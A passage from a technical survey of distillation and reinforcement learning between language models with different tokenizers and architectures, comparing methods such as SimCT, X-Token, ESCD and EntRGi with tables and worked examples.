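By this measure, a mismatch loses four to six points, and spans recover most of them. An artificial mismatch could be harsher than a real one, though. Real tokenizers tend to share their most common tokens, so the tokens they don't share make up a smaller fraction of the text than of the vocabulary.

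### Training only on exact matches

Hou and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about spans. Their strict method trains the student only where one student token and one teacher token cover the same text, and only on the shared vocabulary. The great majority of student tokens had such a match, though a much smaller share of the vocabularies overlapped. The pair with the smallest vocabulary overlap, Granite 4.1 8B and Phi-4-mini, had the most matches.

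At the matched positions, shared tokens held on average at least 99.7 percent of the teacher's probability and at least 99.0 percent of the student's. Most of that probability was on very few tokens. Limiting the comparison to the 16 shared tokens with the highest probability under the student preserved at least 96 percent of the improvement.

They then added a second loss for the unmatched spans, the squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities. For the log gap of 0.80 on "happy" in the previous section, this loss would be 0.64. They tried six weights for this loss on each of three model pairs, and all 18 settings scored 0.27 to 1.20 points lower than the strict method. The smallest drops could be noise, and because the 18 settings share only three baselines, one unusually high baseline score would affect six comparisons. But scores generally fell further as the weight increased,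 which is harder to explain by chance.

To find out why, Hou and colleagues compared gradients, the directions in which each loss would move the student's parameters. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. For reference, they split the matched positions in half and compared the gradients from the two halves. They made all the measurements on students trained with the strict loss alone.

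| Teacher and student | Training step | Cosine, spans and matches | Cosine, two halves of matches | Size of span gradient relative to matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| | 100 | −0.02 | 0.21 | 1.94 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Phi-4-mini | 0 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| | 100 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B base | 0 | −0.36 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
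| | 100 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

The span loss clearly opposed the strict loss only in the third pair, and only early in training. Noise would produce a cosine near zero, but so would useful feedback about something the matched tokens don't cover. The span gradient's relative size matters more in practice, because at a fixed weight the span loss would gradually dominate the updates. That relative size may have grown partly because the strict gradient shrank as the student learned. Hou and colleagues say only that these patterns may help explain the lower scores.

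### Do the two results conflict?

The squared-loss experiment doesn't contradict SimCT's results. The squared loss uses only the text the student wrote, whereas SimCT compares each span with every shared token as an alternative. Hou and colleagues tested one way of using spans, and its failure is weak evidence about the others. Sun and colleagues' results don't show that spans help regardless of how they are scored, either. Without averaging, SimCT's advantage over the baseline for Qwen and Gemma was roughly half as large.

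The real conflict is that Hou and colleagues also ran SimCT, and it lost to the strict method on all three pairs.

| Teacher and student | Before distillation | SimCT | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.2 3B | 26.96 | 31.59 | 32.86 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Phi-4-mini | 36.55 | 41.68 | 42.49 |
| Granite 4.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B base | 29.56 | 46.10 | 47.35 |

The gap was larger with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher and a Granite 4.1 8B student. SimCT scored 56.25, and the strict method with 16 tokens scored 62.46.

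The strict method is nearly the same on paper as Sun and colleagues' baseline, since both use reverse KL on shared tokens. Yet the baseline improved its students by less than one point over fine-tuning, while the strict method improved its students by 6 to 18 points over the original models. I would therefore look for the cause of the disagreement in the training set-ups before the spans.

Hou and colleagues updated the student on 512 responses at a time, each up to 8,192 tokens long, while Sun and colleagues used 64 responses of up to 4,096 tokens. The two papers share no teacher-student pair, and their benchmarks only partly overlap. Hou and colleagues also don't mention the safeguard against inflated scores when they describe their SimCT run.

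SimCT's results have varied elsewhere too. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* and *Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) both used it to distil GLM-Z1-9B into Qwen3.5-2B. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, the student scored 15.8 in the first paper and 29.6 in the second. In the first paper, SimCT was the best of the earlier methods with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, but with MiniMax-M2.7 it improved the student only from 24.7 to 25.0.

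*SimpleOPD* provides some support for discarding the unmatched feedback. (Sun and colleagues use the same name for a different method, their baseline.) The paper's method drops the teacher's feedback wherever tokens don't match, yet it raised Intern-S2-Preview from 34.0 to 55.2 on ProofBench, a test of written mathematical proofs. The paper has no version that includes spans, so we can't tell how much higher the score could have been.

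The same experiments show that feedback on matched tokens can also do harm. The teacher normally produced much longer reasoning than the student's length limit allowed, and its feedback made the student less likely to stop. Responses grew until they hit the limit. Ignoring the teacher's feedback on the tokens that end the reasoning and the answer helped a little, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original student almost eliminated the problem.

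### When the missing tokens are numbers

A small set of missing tokens can matter a great deal if a task depends on them. Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *X-Token* while distilling on a fixed collection of text. Llama 3.2 has a single token for each of the 1,100 two- and three-digit numerals, while Qwen3 splits them into digits. GOLD compares shared tokens directly and matches the rest by rank, so it has no direct match for any of these numerals.

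The table shows what this did to Llama 3.2 1B on the GSM8K word problems and on average over five benchmarks.

| Training | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.69 | 33.96 |
| More text, no teacher | 10.25 | 36.63 |
| Llama 3.2 3B teacher, same tokenizer | 12.89 | 38.40 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, GOLD | 2.56 | 35.03 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, rank matching only | 14.56 | 36.77 |
| Qwen3-4B teacher, X-Token | 15.54 | 38.85 |

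After training with GOLD, the student scored lower on these problems than it had before training, and almost eight points lower than when it was trained without a teacher. Its average score was only 1.6 points lower than without a teacher, so most of the damage does not show in the average. The same failure occurred when OLMo 2 1B was the student, which scored 4.09 with GOLD and 32.83 with X-Token. It did not occur when the teacher was Phi-4-mini, whose vocabulary includes the numerals.

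Sreenivas and colleagues identify two causes. Rank matching can pair a numeral with an unrelated teacher token, such as a special character. The loss on shared tokens also lowers the probability of numerals, because the student's probabilities must add up to one. If the next number is 201, the teacher predicts "2", so the student learns to raise the probability of "2" and lower that of its own token "201".

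Hou and colleagues' strict method avoids the second problem by rescaling the probabilities of the shared tokens to add up to one before comparing them. Raising "2" then means raising it relative to other shared tokens, and the loss does not directly push "201" up or down. Their Qwen2.5 and Llama pair has the same mismatch in numerals, yet the strict method raised the student's GSM8K score from 63.4 to 80.2. GOLD also raised the score, to 70.0, so the larger student or the on-policy training must have helped too. Even so, leaving out the feedback on numerals seems to do little harm in some cases, while converting it badly can do severe damage.

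X-Token converts each student token into a weighted mixture of teacher tokens. For "201", the initial weights are 0.9 on "2", 0.09 on "0" and 0.009 on "1". Nearly all of the student's probability for "201" therefore goes to the first digit, and the comparison barely distinguishes 201 from 250, but the conversion still prevented the failure. It did worse than direct matching when the numerals were already shared. With the Phi teacher, it averaged 37.50, while a variant that kept direct matches and added close ones, such as "Hundreds" with "Hund", averaged 39.18. Sreenivas and colleagues choose between the two by checking in advance whether the tokens that matter for the task are shared, so someone has to know which tokens those are.

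### When a faithful conversion does harm

Byte-prefix marginalization converts the teacher's whole distribution into the student's vocabulary by giving each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that is a prefix of it. Suppose the teacher gives "hap" 0.5, "hat" 0.1 and "sad" 0.3, and the student has tokens for "ha" and "sad" but not for "hap" or "hat". The student's target is then 0.6 for "ha" and 0.3 for "sad". Any probability without a matching student token goes into a leftover category.

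A student token can also be longer than the teacher's. For example, the student uses a single token for the marker that ends its reasoning, while the teacher splits that marker into three. The basic rule would give the marker almost no probability and train the student never to stop reasoning, so the method instead multiplies the teacher's probabilities for the three tokens. Corrected positions and those the method has to skip together make up less than one percent of the text.

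Wang and colleagues distilled each of three teachers into Qwen3.5-2B and averaged the student's scores on six mathematics and programming benchmarks. Their method scored 39.0, 41.5 and 38.7, while the best earlier method for each teacher scored 35.3, 34.9 and 32.8. Their method's scores use the best of three divergences, but it also beat the earlier methods with the default divergence.

Without one further correction, however, the method made the student much worse at writing code. With GLM-Z1-9B as the teacher, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 49 to 9 percent late in training, while mathematics scores held steady. The programs were still syntactically valid, but 84 percent had wrongly indented blocks.

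The cause was positions where the student's token consists only of spaces or tabs. Suppose a line needs eight spaces, which the teacher writes as two tokens of four and the student as one token of eight. The converted target trains the student to write the four-space token. The teacher would then write four more spaces, but the student normally uses that token for a line indented by four, so it may start writing code too early. The target reflects both how far to indent and how the teacher's tokenizer divides the spaces.

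Ignoring the teacher at these positions, which are about 3.5 percent of the aligned positions in code, prevented the collapse, but ignoring it at the same number of random other positions did not. SimCT, GOLD and rank matching showed no comparable collapse on the same data, and none of them reproduces the teacher's choices byte for byte.

### Rewarding any valid completion

Liu and colleagues argue that the conversion can also be too specific in ordinary words. Suppose the teacher predicts "Bread", which is one token in its vocabulary, and the student has written "Br". The student could finish the word with "ead", or with "eads" if it has that token. Byte-prefix marginalization sets a separate target for each. Liu and colleagues' method, event-set completion distillation (ESCD), trains only their total:

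loss = −M · ln( p(ead) + p(eads) )

M is the probability that the teacher gave to "Bread" and to longer tokens that begin with it, such as "Breads". If M is 0.4 and the student gives the two endings 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 0.4 · ln 2 ≈ 0.28. Moving probability from one ending to the other doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on their total, 0.5. The loss groups tokens deliberately, but unlike Sun and colleagues' mergers, it combines only tokens that begin with the same required letters. In a sample of student responses, over 99 percent of the probability the teacher gave to words the student had partly written was on words the student could finish with one more token.

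Liu and colleagues tested the idea without training by comparing gradients with a reference that counts every way the student could spell the teacher's token. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, training on the total probability of the endings scored 0.85. Giving no feedback on endings (no completion loss) scored 0.74, and training on one arbitrarily chosen ending did worse, at 0.43. The reference also adds up probabilities across spellings, so it somewhat favours the total.

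The trained students improved most at programming. A Qwen3.5-2B student trained with ESCD scored 31.0 on LiveCodeBench and 30.0 on TACO, two sets of programming problems. With the same teacher, byte-prefix marginalization brought the same student to only 15.4 and 11.5. ESCD keeps that method's targets at the start of a teacher token but drops most of those inside and across tokens, so some of the gain may come from leaving out that feedback.

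## Reward models that split text differently from the model they train

A reward model that gives a finished answer a single score can use a different tokenizer from the policy. A program converts the policy's tokens back into text, and the reward model splits that text with its own tokenizer and scores the whole answer. GRPO, for example, samples several answers to the same question and gives each an *advantage*, its score minus the group's average (usually divided by the spread of the scores). Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the reward model's token boundaries don't matter.

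A single score leaves credit assignment unsolved. More detailed feedback would help, but it depends on how the text is split into tokens. A token-level reward belongs to a position in the reward model's token sequence, and the policy may have no token there. A gradient through the reward model shows how the score would change if the reward model's input tokens changed, which is only useful to a policy that can produce those tokens. A probability ratio compares how likely two models are to produce the same token after the same text, but there may be no such token if their tokenizers differ.

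### Dividing the reward for one word

Suppose the reward for each token is its log-probability under a second language model, the verifier. The policy generates "happiness" as one token, but the verifier splits it into "happi" and "ness", with log-probabilities of −1.2 and −0.3. Summing them gives the policy's token a reward of −1.5, and averaging them gives it −0.75.

Summing gives the verifier's log-probability for the whole word. Averaging weights the verifier's tokens equally, as if each were a separate judgement. That might suit ratings of quality, but with log-probabilities it makes the reward depend on how many tokens the verifier splits the word into. If the verifier had split the word as hap|pi|ness with the same total, the average would have been −0.5.

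The opposite case is harder, when the verifier has a single token for "happiness", with a score of −1.5, and the policy has written hap|piness. Dividing by characters gives hap three ninths of the total, −0.5, and piness six ninths, −1.0. This assumes that every letter is equally surprising, which is rarely true within a word. Once "hap" has appeared, "piness" may be almost certain from the context, and a fair division might be −1.4 and −0.1. The character rule would then assign most of the penalty to the more predictable part. The right division can't be determined from the verifier's single score alone. The exact conversion by Phan and colleagues could recover it in principle, but it takes a lot of computation.

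How much the division matters depends on how the training algorithm assigns credit. Some algorithms credit each token with only its own reward. Others add all the rewards that come after it, because an early choice affects what follows. The last two columns of the table show this second kind of credit, counting only rewards within the word.

| Rule | Reward, hap | Reward, piness | Credit, hap | Credit, piness |
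|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by characters | −0.50 | −1.00 | −1.50 | −1.00 |
| Divide evenly by tokens | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.50 | −0.75 |
| Put it all on the last token | 0 | −1.50 | −1.50 | −1.50 |
| Give nothing if boundaries differ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any rule that preserves the total gives hap the same credit and changes only the credit for piness. Putting the whole reward on the last token has the same effect as treating the word as a single action. The policy's log-probability for "happiness" is the sum of its log-probabilities for hap and piness, so a reward for the word multiplies both tokens' gradients by the same number. This method doesn't require guessing where in the word the problem lies, but it can't penalize one token without penalizing the other.

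On-policy distillation can assign credit by chunk in the same way. Hou and colleagues' squared loss weights every token in a span equally, while SimpleOPD assigns credit as described in the last row of the table.

### Characters, sentences and quotations

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) uses the character rule. The reward is high when a verifier from another model family assigns high probability to the policy's text, so training needs no correct answers or human ratings. If the policy splits "unhappiness" into un|happiness and the verifier splits it into unhappi|ness, two sevenths of the log-probability of "unhappi" goes to "un" and five sevenths to "happiness", which also gets all of the log-probability of "ness". The shares always add up to the verifier's total log-probability for the text.

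The next step in their method partly undoes this. It compares the policy's eight answers to a prompt position by position, so the fifth token of one answer is compared with the fifth tokens of the others. Long tokens tend to have higher total surprise because they cover more text, so an answer can look worse at that position just because its fifth token is longer.

The training still worked to a degree. Two other language models, acting as judges, preferred the trained versions of small policies to the originals in 52.5 to 71.4 percent of comparisons. A 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with the largest Gemma verifier won 70.0 percent. It won 63.0 percent when its own original model was the verifier, which requires no conversion between tokenizers, so the stronger verifier more than made up for whatever the conversion lost. But a verifier with random weights also produced a win rate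 of 55.8 percent, so some of the gain did not come from the verifier's knowledge of language.

Gorbett and Shirazi also define a version with one reward per answer, the average over the verifier's own tokens, which needs no alignment between the two models' tokens. They argue for summing over averaging without testing it, and they report no comparison between the two versions, so it is unclear whether the token-level reward justifies the extra work of aligning tokens.

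Larger units of text are easier to align with the policy's tokens. In *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025), Qiu, Li and colleagues score an answer sentence by sentence. A sentence's reward is the reward model's score for the text up to the end of that sentence, minus its score up to the end of the previous one, with a learned weight for each sentence. The reward goes to the policy token that contains the sentence's last character, and earlier tokens share the credit.

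Finding the token that ends a sentence takes some care even with one tokenizer. Qiu and colleagues look up each sentence's end by its character position in the original string. They first considered tokenizing each sentence separately and joining the results, but this didn't always produce the same tokens as tokenizing the whole text. For instance, several spaces in a row can merge into one token.

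A policy trained with a reward for each sentence beat one trained with a single score per answer in 58.5 percent of comparisons, but in only 51.4 percent after correcting for length. The reward model and the policy both came from the Llama 3 family, so the experiment doesn't test the method on models with different vocabularies. The position lookup should still work with other tokenizers, because a misplaced boundary would shift a sentence's reward by only about a token.

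*TEXT2GRAD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model that writes a critique, quoting phrases from the answer that it labels as good or poor. A program finds each quotation by its character position, and every policy token inside it gets a reward of +1 or −1. The rest of the answer gets zero, as does any part of a quotation where token boundaries don't match. A mismatch is likely at the first word of a quotation, because many tokenizers include the preceding space in a word's token and a quotation normally leaves it out.

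Rewarding each token makes the total reward depend on the policy's tokenizer. If the reward model marks "happiness" as good, the word earns 1 as a single token and 2 when split into hap|piness. Wang and colleagues tried other ways of weighting the tokens within a quotation. In summarising Reddit posts, equal rewards scored 0.291 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with human-written summaries. Concentrating the reward on nouns and verbs scored 0.237, and concentrating it on the first tokens scored 0.253. Neither alternative kept a word's total the same under different tokenizers, so the effect of doing so remains an open question.

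The paper cites the low share of quotations that don't appear word for word in the answer, 0.93 to 2.47 percent, as evidence that the method copes with different tokenizers. But an exact quotation can still begin or end in the middle of a policy token, and the paper gives no rate for that. The zero-reward rule makes such errors fairly harmless, since a missing reward only weakens the feedback, whereas a misplaced one would change the probability of the wrong token.

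### Gradients through the reward model

A reward model can also show in which direction to change a text to raise its score. It first converts each token into an *embedding*, a vector of numbers. The score is a smooth function of these vectors, so its gradient shows how changing each one would raise or lower the score. This gradient is hard to pass back to a policy that chooses whole tokens.

*Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues, 2026) does this with diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in tokens over many rounds. At each masked position, the policy assigns a probability to every token. The paper's method, EntRGi, blends the average of all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities, with the embedding of one sampled token, and feeds the result to the reward model. The blend stays close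 to the average when the policy is confident. It moves towards the sampled token when the policy is uncertain, because an average of many unrelated words is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The gradient then adjusts the policy's scores for each token before the policy chooses one.

This requires an embedding in the reward model for every token the policy might choose. If the reward model's vocabulary lacks a token, EntRGi uses a vector of zeros. Tejaswi and colleagues describe such tokens as receiving no gradient, but zero is not neutral once the probabilities have to add up to one. If q is a token's probability and s is the effect of its embedding on the reward, the push on the token's score is

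push = q · (s − average of s),

where the average is weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the following invented example, the reward model has no token for "joyful", and the average is 0.4 · 2 + 0.2 · (−1) + 0.4 · 0 = 0.6.

| Token | Probability | Effect on reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| glad | 0.4 | 2 | 0.56 |
| sad | 0.2 | −1 | −0.32 |
| joyful | 0.4 | 0 (no embedding) | −0.24 |

The update makes "joyful" less likely even though the reward model never assessed it. A negative average would have made it more likely. Sreenivas and colleagues' experiments with GOLD had a similar side effect on numerals.

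The reward model also receives one vector for each of the policy's tokens. Even when it has embeddings for both "hap" and "piness", its own tokenizer may normally encode "happiness" as a single token, in which case the reward model has to score a sequence of tokens that was rare in its training data.

Despite these problems, the gradients helped when Tejaswi and colleagues used two small reward models to guide LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model. One reward model was based on Llama 3.2 (55 percent vocabulary overlap) and the other on Qwen3 (45 percent). They sampled four answers to each prompt in RewardBench 2, a set of varied test prompts. They compared this method with ordinary sampling, which uses the reward model only to pick the best finished answer and so isn't affected by the mismatch.

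| Reward model | Best of four, no guidance | Best of four, EntRGi | Average, no guidance | Average, EntRGi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | 5.34 | 6.40 | 3.73 | 4.50 |
| Qwen-based | 1.77 | 2.80 | 0.52 | 1.31 |

These scores come from the same reward models that guided the text. Tejaswi and colleagues report no score from an outside judge for the mismatched pairs, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the reward model's errors. In their experiments with matching tokenizers, an outside judge's scores collapsed when they took more than about four gradient steps per round; they used three. They list a more principled treatment of mismatched tokenizers as future work.

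### The same text and reward with different tokens

Even when the whole text gets a single score, the policy's update depends on which tokens the trainer strengthens. Most vocabularies allow a word to be split into tokens in several ways. A policy with a token for "The" may also have tokens for "T" and "he", and it will sometimes produce the word in two pieces. If the training program receives only the text and tokenizes it again, it strengthens "The", a token the policy didn't choose. Engineers avoid this by passing the original tokens along with the text.

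Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how much a training update changes when the same text is split into different tokens. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a sum is correct.) They computed one update from a batch of eight answers by Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was learning to add three-digit numbers. They then split some of the tokens into two smaller ones, kept the text and reward fixed, and computed the update again from the same starting point. For comparison, they also computed an update from a different batch.

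Splitting one random token per answer, about one token in 25, moved the update 0.556 times as far as changing the batch did, with the distance between two updates measured relative to their average length. Changing the batch is itself a large disturbance, since updates from two batches had an average cosine of only about 0.31 and so pointed in quite different directions.

The effect grew with the number of split tokens and depended on which ones Dong and Qin split. The last column of the table shows how closely the shifts from different batches align. It is 0 if they have no common direction and 1 if they are identical.

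| Tokens split | Share of tokens | Shift relative to a new batch | Shared direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest in each answer | 4% | 0.715 | 0.160 |
| One at random | 4% | 0.556 | 0.037 |
| Latest in each answer | 4% | 0.433 | 0.026 |
| Several at random | 3% | 0.475 | 0.026 |
| Several at random | 10% | 0.730 | 0.067 |
| Several at random | 33% | 0.945 | 0.145 |

The early and late tokens differ in more than position, because an answer tends to begin and end with different words. The rise with the share of split tokens also appeared in two Qwen3 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, where it was smallest. Dong and Qin normally trained only a small set of added parameters. When they trained all the model's parameters instead, the average shift fell from 0.764 to 0.511. Comparing raw gradients, without the optimizer, reduced the figure for one random token from 0.556 to 0.426.

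The shared direction matters because shifts with a common direction add up over many batches, while random shifts would mostly cancel. Changing the batch gave only 0.011 on the same measure. At 0.145, the common part would outweigh the random part after about eight batches, if the direction persists as the model learns. Dong and Qin found a shared direction at each of three stages of training, but they didn't check whether it was the same direction each time.

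It also implies that larger batches would increase the relative effect, because averaging over more answers shrinks the differences between batches but not the common shift. Dong and Qin estimate that the 0.556 would double at about 650 answers per batch, but they haven't tested this.

### Why reweighting cannot remove the effect

Dong and Qin prove that weighting tokens differently, for example by dividing by the number of tokens, cannot cancel the effect in a simple model with four possible texts. Suppose the texts have probabilities 0.2 for aa, 0.3 for ab, 0.4 for ba and 0.1 for bb, and the policy produces ab and gets a reward.

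If each text is one token, the policy has a single table with four scores. A training step of weight λ raises the score of ab and lowers every other score by λ times its probability. With λ = 1, ba falls by 0.4 and bb by 0.1. Beforehand, ba was four times as likely as bb. Afterwards the ratio is

4 · exp(−0.4 + 0.1) ≈ 2.96.

If each letter is a token, the policy has three tables: one for the first letter, one for the letter after a, and one for the letter after b. Training on ab changes the first two. The ratio of the probability of ba to that of bb depends only on the third, so it stays at exactly 4, whatever weights the first two steps have.

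The two tokenizations can agree on this ratio only if λ is zero, so the one-token policy learns nothing. To match it, the two-token policy can't change either. Any nonzero weight on the first letter would change the probability of a, and any nonzero weight on the second would change the probability of b after a, so both weights must be zero. The proof holds however a method computes the weights, including with clipping and probability ratios. The only exception is when ba and bb start out equally likely.

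The proof applies to separate tables. A neural network uses the same parameters for every context, so training on ab can also change what the model predicts after b. For networks, the evidence is that all five training objectives Dong and Qin tried left a substantial shift.

### How often re-encoding happens in practice

Dong and Qin also measured how often re-encoding changes tokens without deliberate splitting. They sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in three settings, decoded them and tokenized the text again. This changed up to 5.2 percent of Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers to school mathematics problems, and no more than 0.4 percent of answers from any other model. The affected answers differed in 2.6 tokens on average, so re-encoding changed at most 0.08 percent of tokens in any setting. The smallest share in the splitting experiments was 3 percent, more than 30 times higher.

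Most of the changes also went in the opposite direction, with re-encoding reducing the token count in 201 of the 274 stretches of text it changed and increasing it in only 8. Natural merges were too rare for Dong and Qin to test their effect at a comparable rate.

Finally, Dong and Qin tested whether the shifts affect what a model learns. They trained 18 pairs of models on fixed sets of answers to mathematics problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one model in each pair. The model with the original tokens finished with the higher score in 14 pairs, and its average advantage over all 18 was 1.6 percentage points (95 percent interval −1.2 to 3.8). Their pre-registered analysis, which excluded pairs in which the model with the original tokens scored below 10 percent, gave an average advantage of 2.9 points (1.0 to 4.6). But the two pairs it excluded both favoured the split tokens, and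 Dong and Qin present the result for all 18 first.

Training was noisy enough that changing only the order of the batches produced differences between paired models with a standard deviation of 9.9 points. It is therefore plausible but uncertain that splitting a tenth of the tokens slightly reduces accuracy. The natural rate of such splits is more than a hundred times lower.

### Probability ratios when models share experience

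Probability ratios cause more problems when a different model wrote the text. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) train several models at once on the same problems and let them learn from one another's answers. A policy-gradient update is designed for text that the learner wrote. When another model wrote it, the trainer can correct for the difference by multiplying the update by an *importance ratio*, the learner's probability for the text divided by the other model's. If the learner is half as likely to write the text as the other model was, the text counts half as much.

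The author's probabilities belong to its own tokens. Liu and colleagues add up the author's log-probabilities within each word, taking words to be whatever stands between spaces, and divide the total evenly among the learner's tokens for that word. Suppose the author wrote "happiness" as one token at −1.5, and the learner gives hap −1.4 and piness −0.1. Both models consider the word equally likely, so the true ratio is 1. The converted values are −0.75 for each token, which gives

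hap: exp(−1.4 + 0.75) ≈ 0.52

piness: exp(−0.1 + 0.75) ≈ 1.92.

The product is still 1, so the error cancels over the whole word. It doesn't cancel if the trainer applies the ratios token by token, as GRPO normally does. GRPO also limits how far a ratio can take an update, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. If the answer was correct, "hap" would get about half the credit it should, and "piness" would get none because its ratio is above the limit.

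Liu and colleagues use the converted values to estimate a ratio for the whole answer, which avoids this error. Other errors remain where the two tokenizations divide the text into different words or leave part of it uncovered. Because the ratio is the exponential of a sum, small errors compound. An error of 0.02 per word, always in the same direction, would make the ratio for a 200-word answer wrong by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. Errors in random directions would mostly cancel. Splitting text into words is also much coarser in Chinese or Japanese, where a whole sentence may contain no spaces.

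One alternative is to treat the text as if the learner had written it and use the learner's own earlier probabilities in the denominator. This avoids the conversion, but it also removes the correction for another model having written the text.

Liu and colleagues also tested two methods that share less information and don't need the other model's probabilities. In one, the models exchange only the scores of their answers, which each learner uses to calculate whether its own answers are better or worse than average. In the other, a learner that has failed a problem receives a correct solution from a model that solved it, encodes the text with its own tokenizer and trains on it as a positive example. In the settings they evaluated, passing on correct solutions offered the best balance between stable training and exposure to answers the learner wouldn't have produced alone.

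## Distillation from transformers into other architectures

Even when a teacher and student share a tokenizer, so that their outputs need no conversion, they may use different forms to store the text they have read. The student may also have lost information the teacher used to make its prediction.

Most language models are *transformers*, which combine information from different positions in a text through a mechanism called *attention*. Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts. To get a model that requires less, researchers often replace some or all of the attention in a trained transformer and use the original model as the teacher, instead of training a new design from scratch.

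### What a fixed memory leaves out

A transformer layer contains several attention heads. For each token, a head computes three vectors: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the newest query with the key of every token so far and returns a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ wᵢ vᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ/√d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

Here d is the width of the vectors. Any earlier token might match a later query, so the head keeps every key and value in a cache that grows with the text.

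*Linear attention* replaces the exponential with a product φ(q)·φ(kᵢ), where φ transforms each vector separately. The query then factors out of the sum, and the head needs only a running total:

S = Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ, output = S φ(q)

Each token adds to S, but S stays the same size. *State-space models* such as Mamba also have a fixed-size state, and its old contents fade at a rate that depends on the input.

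For one head of width 128 at 32,768 tokens, the attention cache holds 2 × 128 × 32,768 numbers, about 8.4 million. The linear state is a 128 × 128 matrix of 16,384 numbers, 512 times fewer.

The drawback is that stored items interfere with each other. Suppose a head stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 10 under the key (0.6, 0.8) (omitting φ for simplicity). Looking up the first key returns 5 · 1 + 10 · 0.6 = 11 instead of 5. Attention avoids most of this interference because the exponential exaggerates differences between matches. With scores of 10 and 6, it puts 98 percent of the weight on the first value and returns 5.09.

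Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention common in recent conversions, reduces the interference by adding only the difference between the new value and what the state already returns for that key. In the example, the state already returns 3 for the second key, so the head adds 7. The second lookup now returns exactly 10, but the first is still wrong, at 9.2. Under any update rule, a 128 × 128 state can return at most 128 arbitrary values exactly.

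Losing information from its state limits what a student can learn from accurate feedback. Suppose a document gives a code number early on, and the teacher later predicts each digit with certainty. If the student's state no longer holds the number, and all digits are equally common in training, the student minimizes forward KL by giving each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. Its loss then stays at ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, per digit. The teacher's feedback is in the student's own tokens, but the student no longer has the information it needs to predict the right ones.

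### Converting a transformer step by step

*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes the three stages in which MOHAWK, a 2024 method, made the conversion. MOHAWK treats both attention and a state-space layer as a *mixing matrix*, a table of how much each position takes from every earlier position.

1. Each new layer learns to produce a mixing matrix close to that of the attention it replaces.
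2. Each new block learns to match the teacher's hidden states.
3. The student takes over the teacher's remaining weights, and the whole model learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

In the first two stages, each layer takes its input from the teacher, so an error in one layer doesn't affect the next. Errors can build up only when the layers run together, and the third stage trains the student to correct them.

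*Attention to Mamba*, by Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026), uses linear attention as an intermediate step between a transformer and a Mamba model. The teacher is Pythia-1B, a transformer with a billion parameters, and the student keeps no attention. In the first stage, a small network learns a function φ that makes linear attention imitate the teacher's attention, while the rest of the model stays fixed. The researchers then copy the resulting keys, queries and values into the corresponding parts of a Mamba layer and set Mamba's extra components so that they initially do nothing. In the second stage, they train nearly the whole model to predict the next word in ordinary text, without using the teacher's probabilities.

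The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. Lower perplexity is better. Lambada tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Perplexity | Lambada |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 13.86 | 42.07 |
| Linear attention, then training on text | 14.89 | 30.60 |
| Full method | 14.01 | 32.74 |
| First stage only | 25.71 | 12.12 |
| Second stage only | 15.74 | 25.54 |

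Direct distillation into Mamba, without the intermediate form, left perplexity above 100. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, a programming error had prevented proper training of the parts that control how the state fades.)

The student almost matches its teacher in perplexity but scores more than nine points lower on Lambada. The missing word appears earlier in about 80 percent of Lambada passages, so a model can often answer by retrieving it. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which don't require retrieval. The perplexity comparison may also favor the student, because it trained on the same collection of web text that supplied the test, while Pythia trained on a broader mix. Increasing the student's training from 3 billion to 10 billion tokens raised its Lambada score only from 30.91 to 32.74.

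### Finding the heads that retrieve

Bick and colleagues trace the loss to a few attention heads. For example, a prompt might list ingredients and amounts, including "scallops:50", and later ask for the amount of scallops. One kind of head gathers the word and the number into the vector for the line break that follows them. Another kind finds the line break that matches the question and copies its number.

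Bick and colleagues find these heads by switching off each of the teacher's heads in turn and measuring how far accuracy drops on an artificial lookup task. They keep the heads whose removal lowers accuracy the most, replace the others with state-space heads, and distil. Their Llama-3.2-1B teacher has 512 heads. The table's two middle columns give the student's average score as a percentage of the teacher's.

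| Heads kept | Knowledge tasks | Retrieval-heavy tasks | Artificial lookup, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% | 13.2 |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% | 90.0 |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% | 99.0 |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% | 99.3 |
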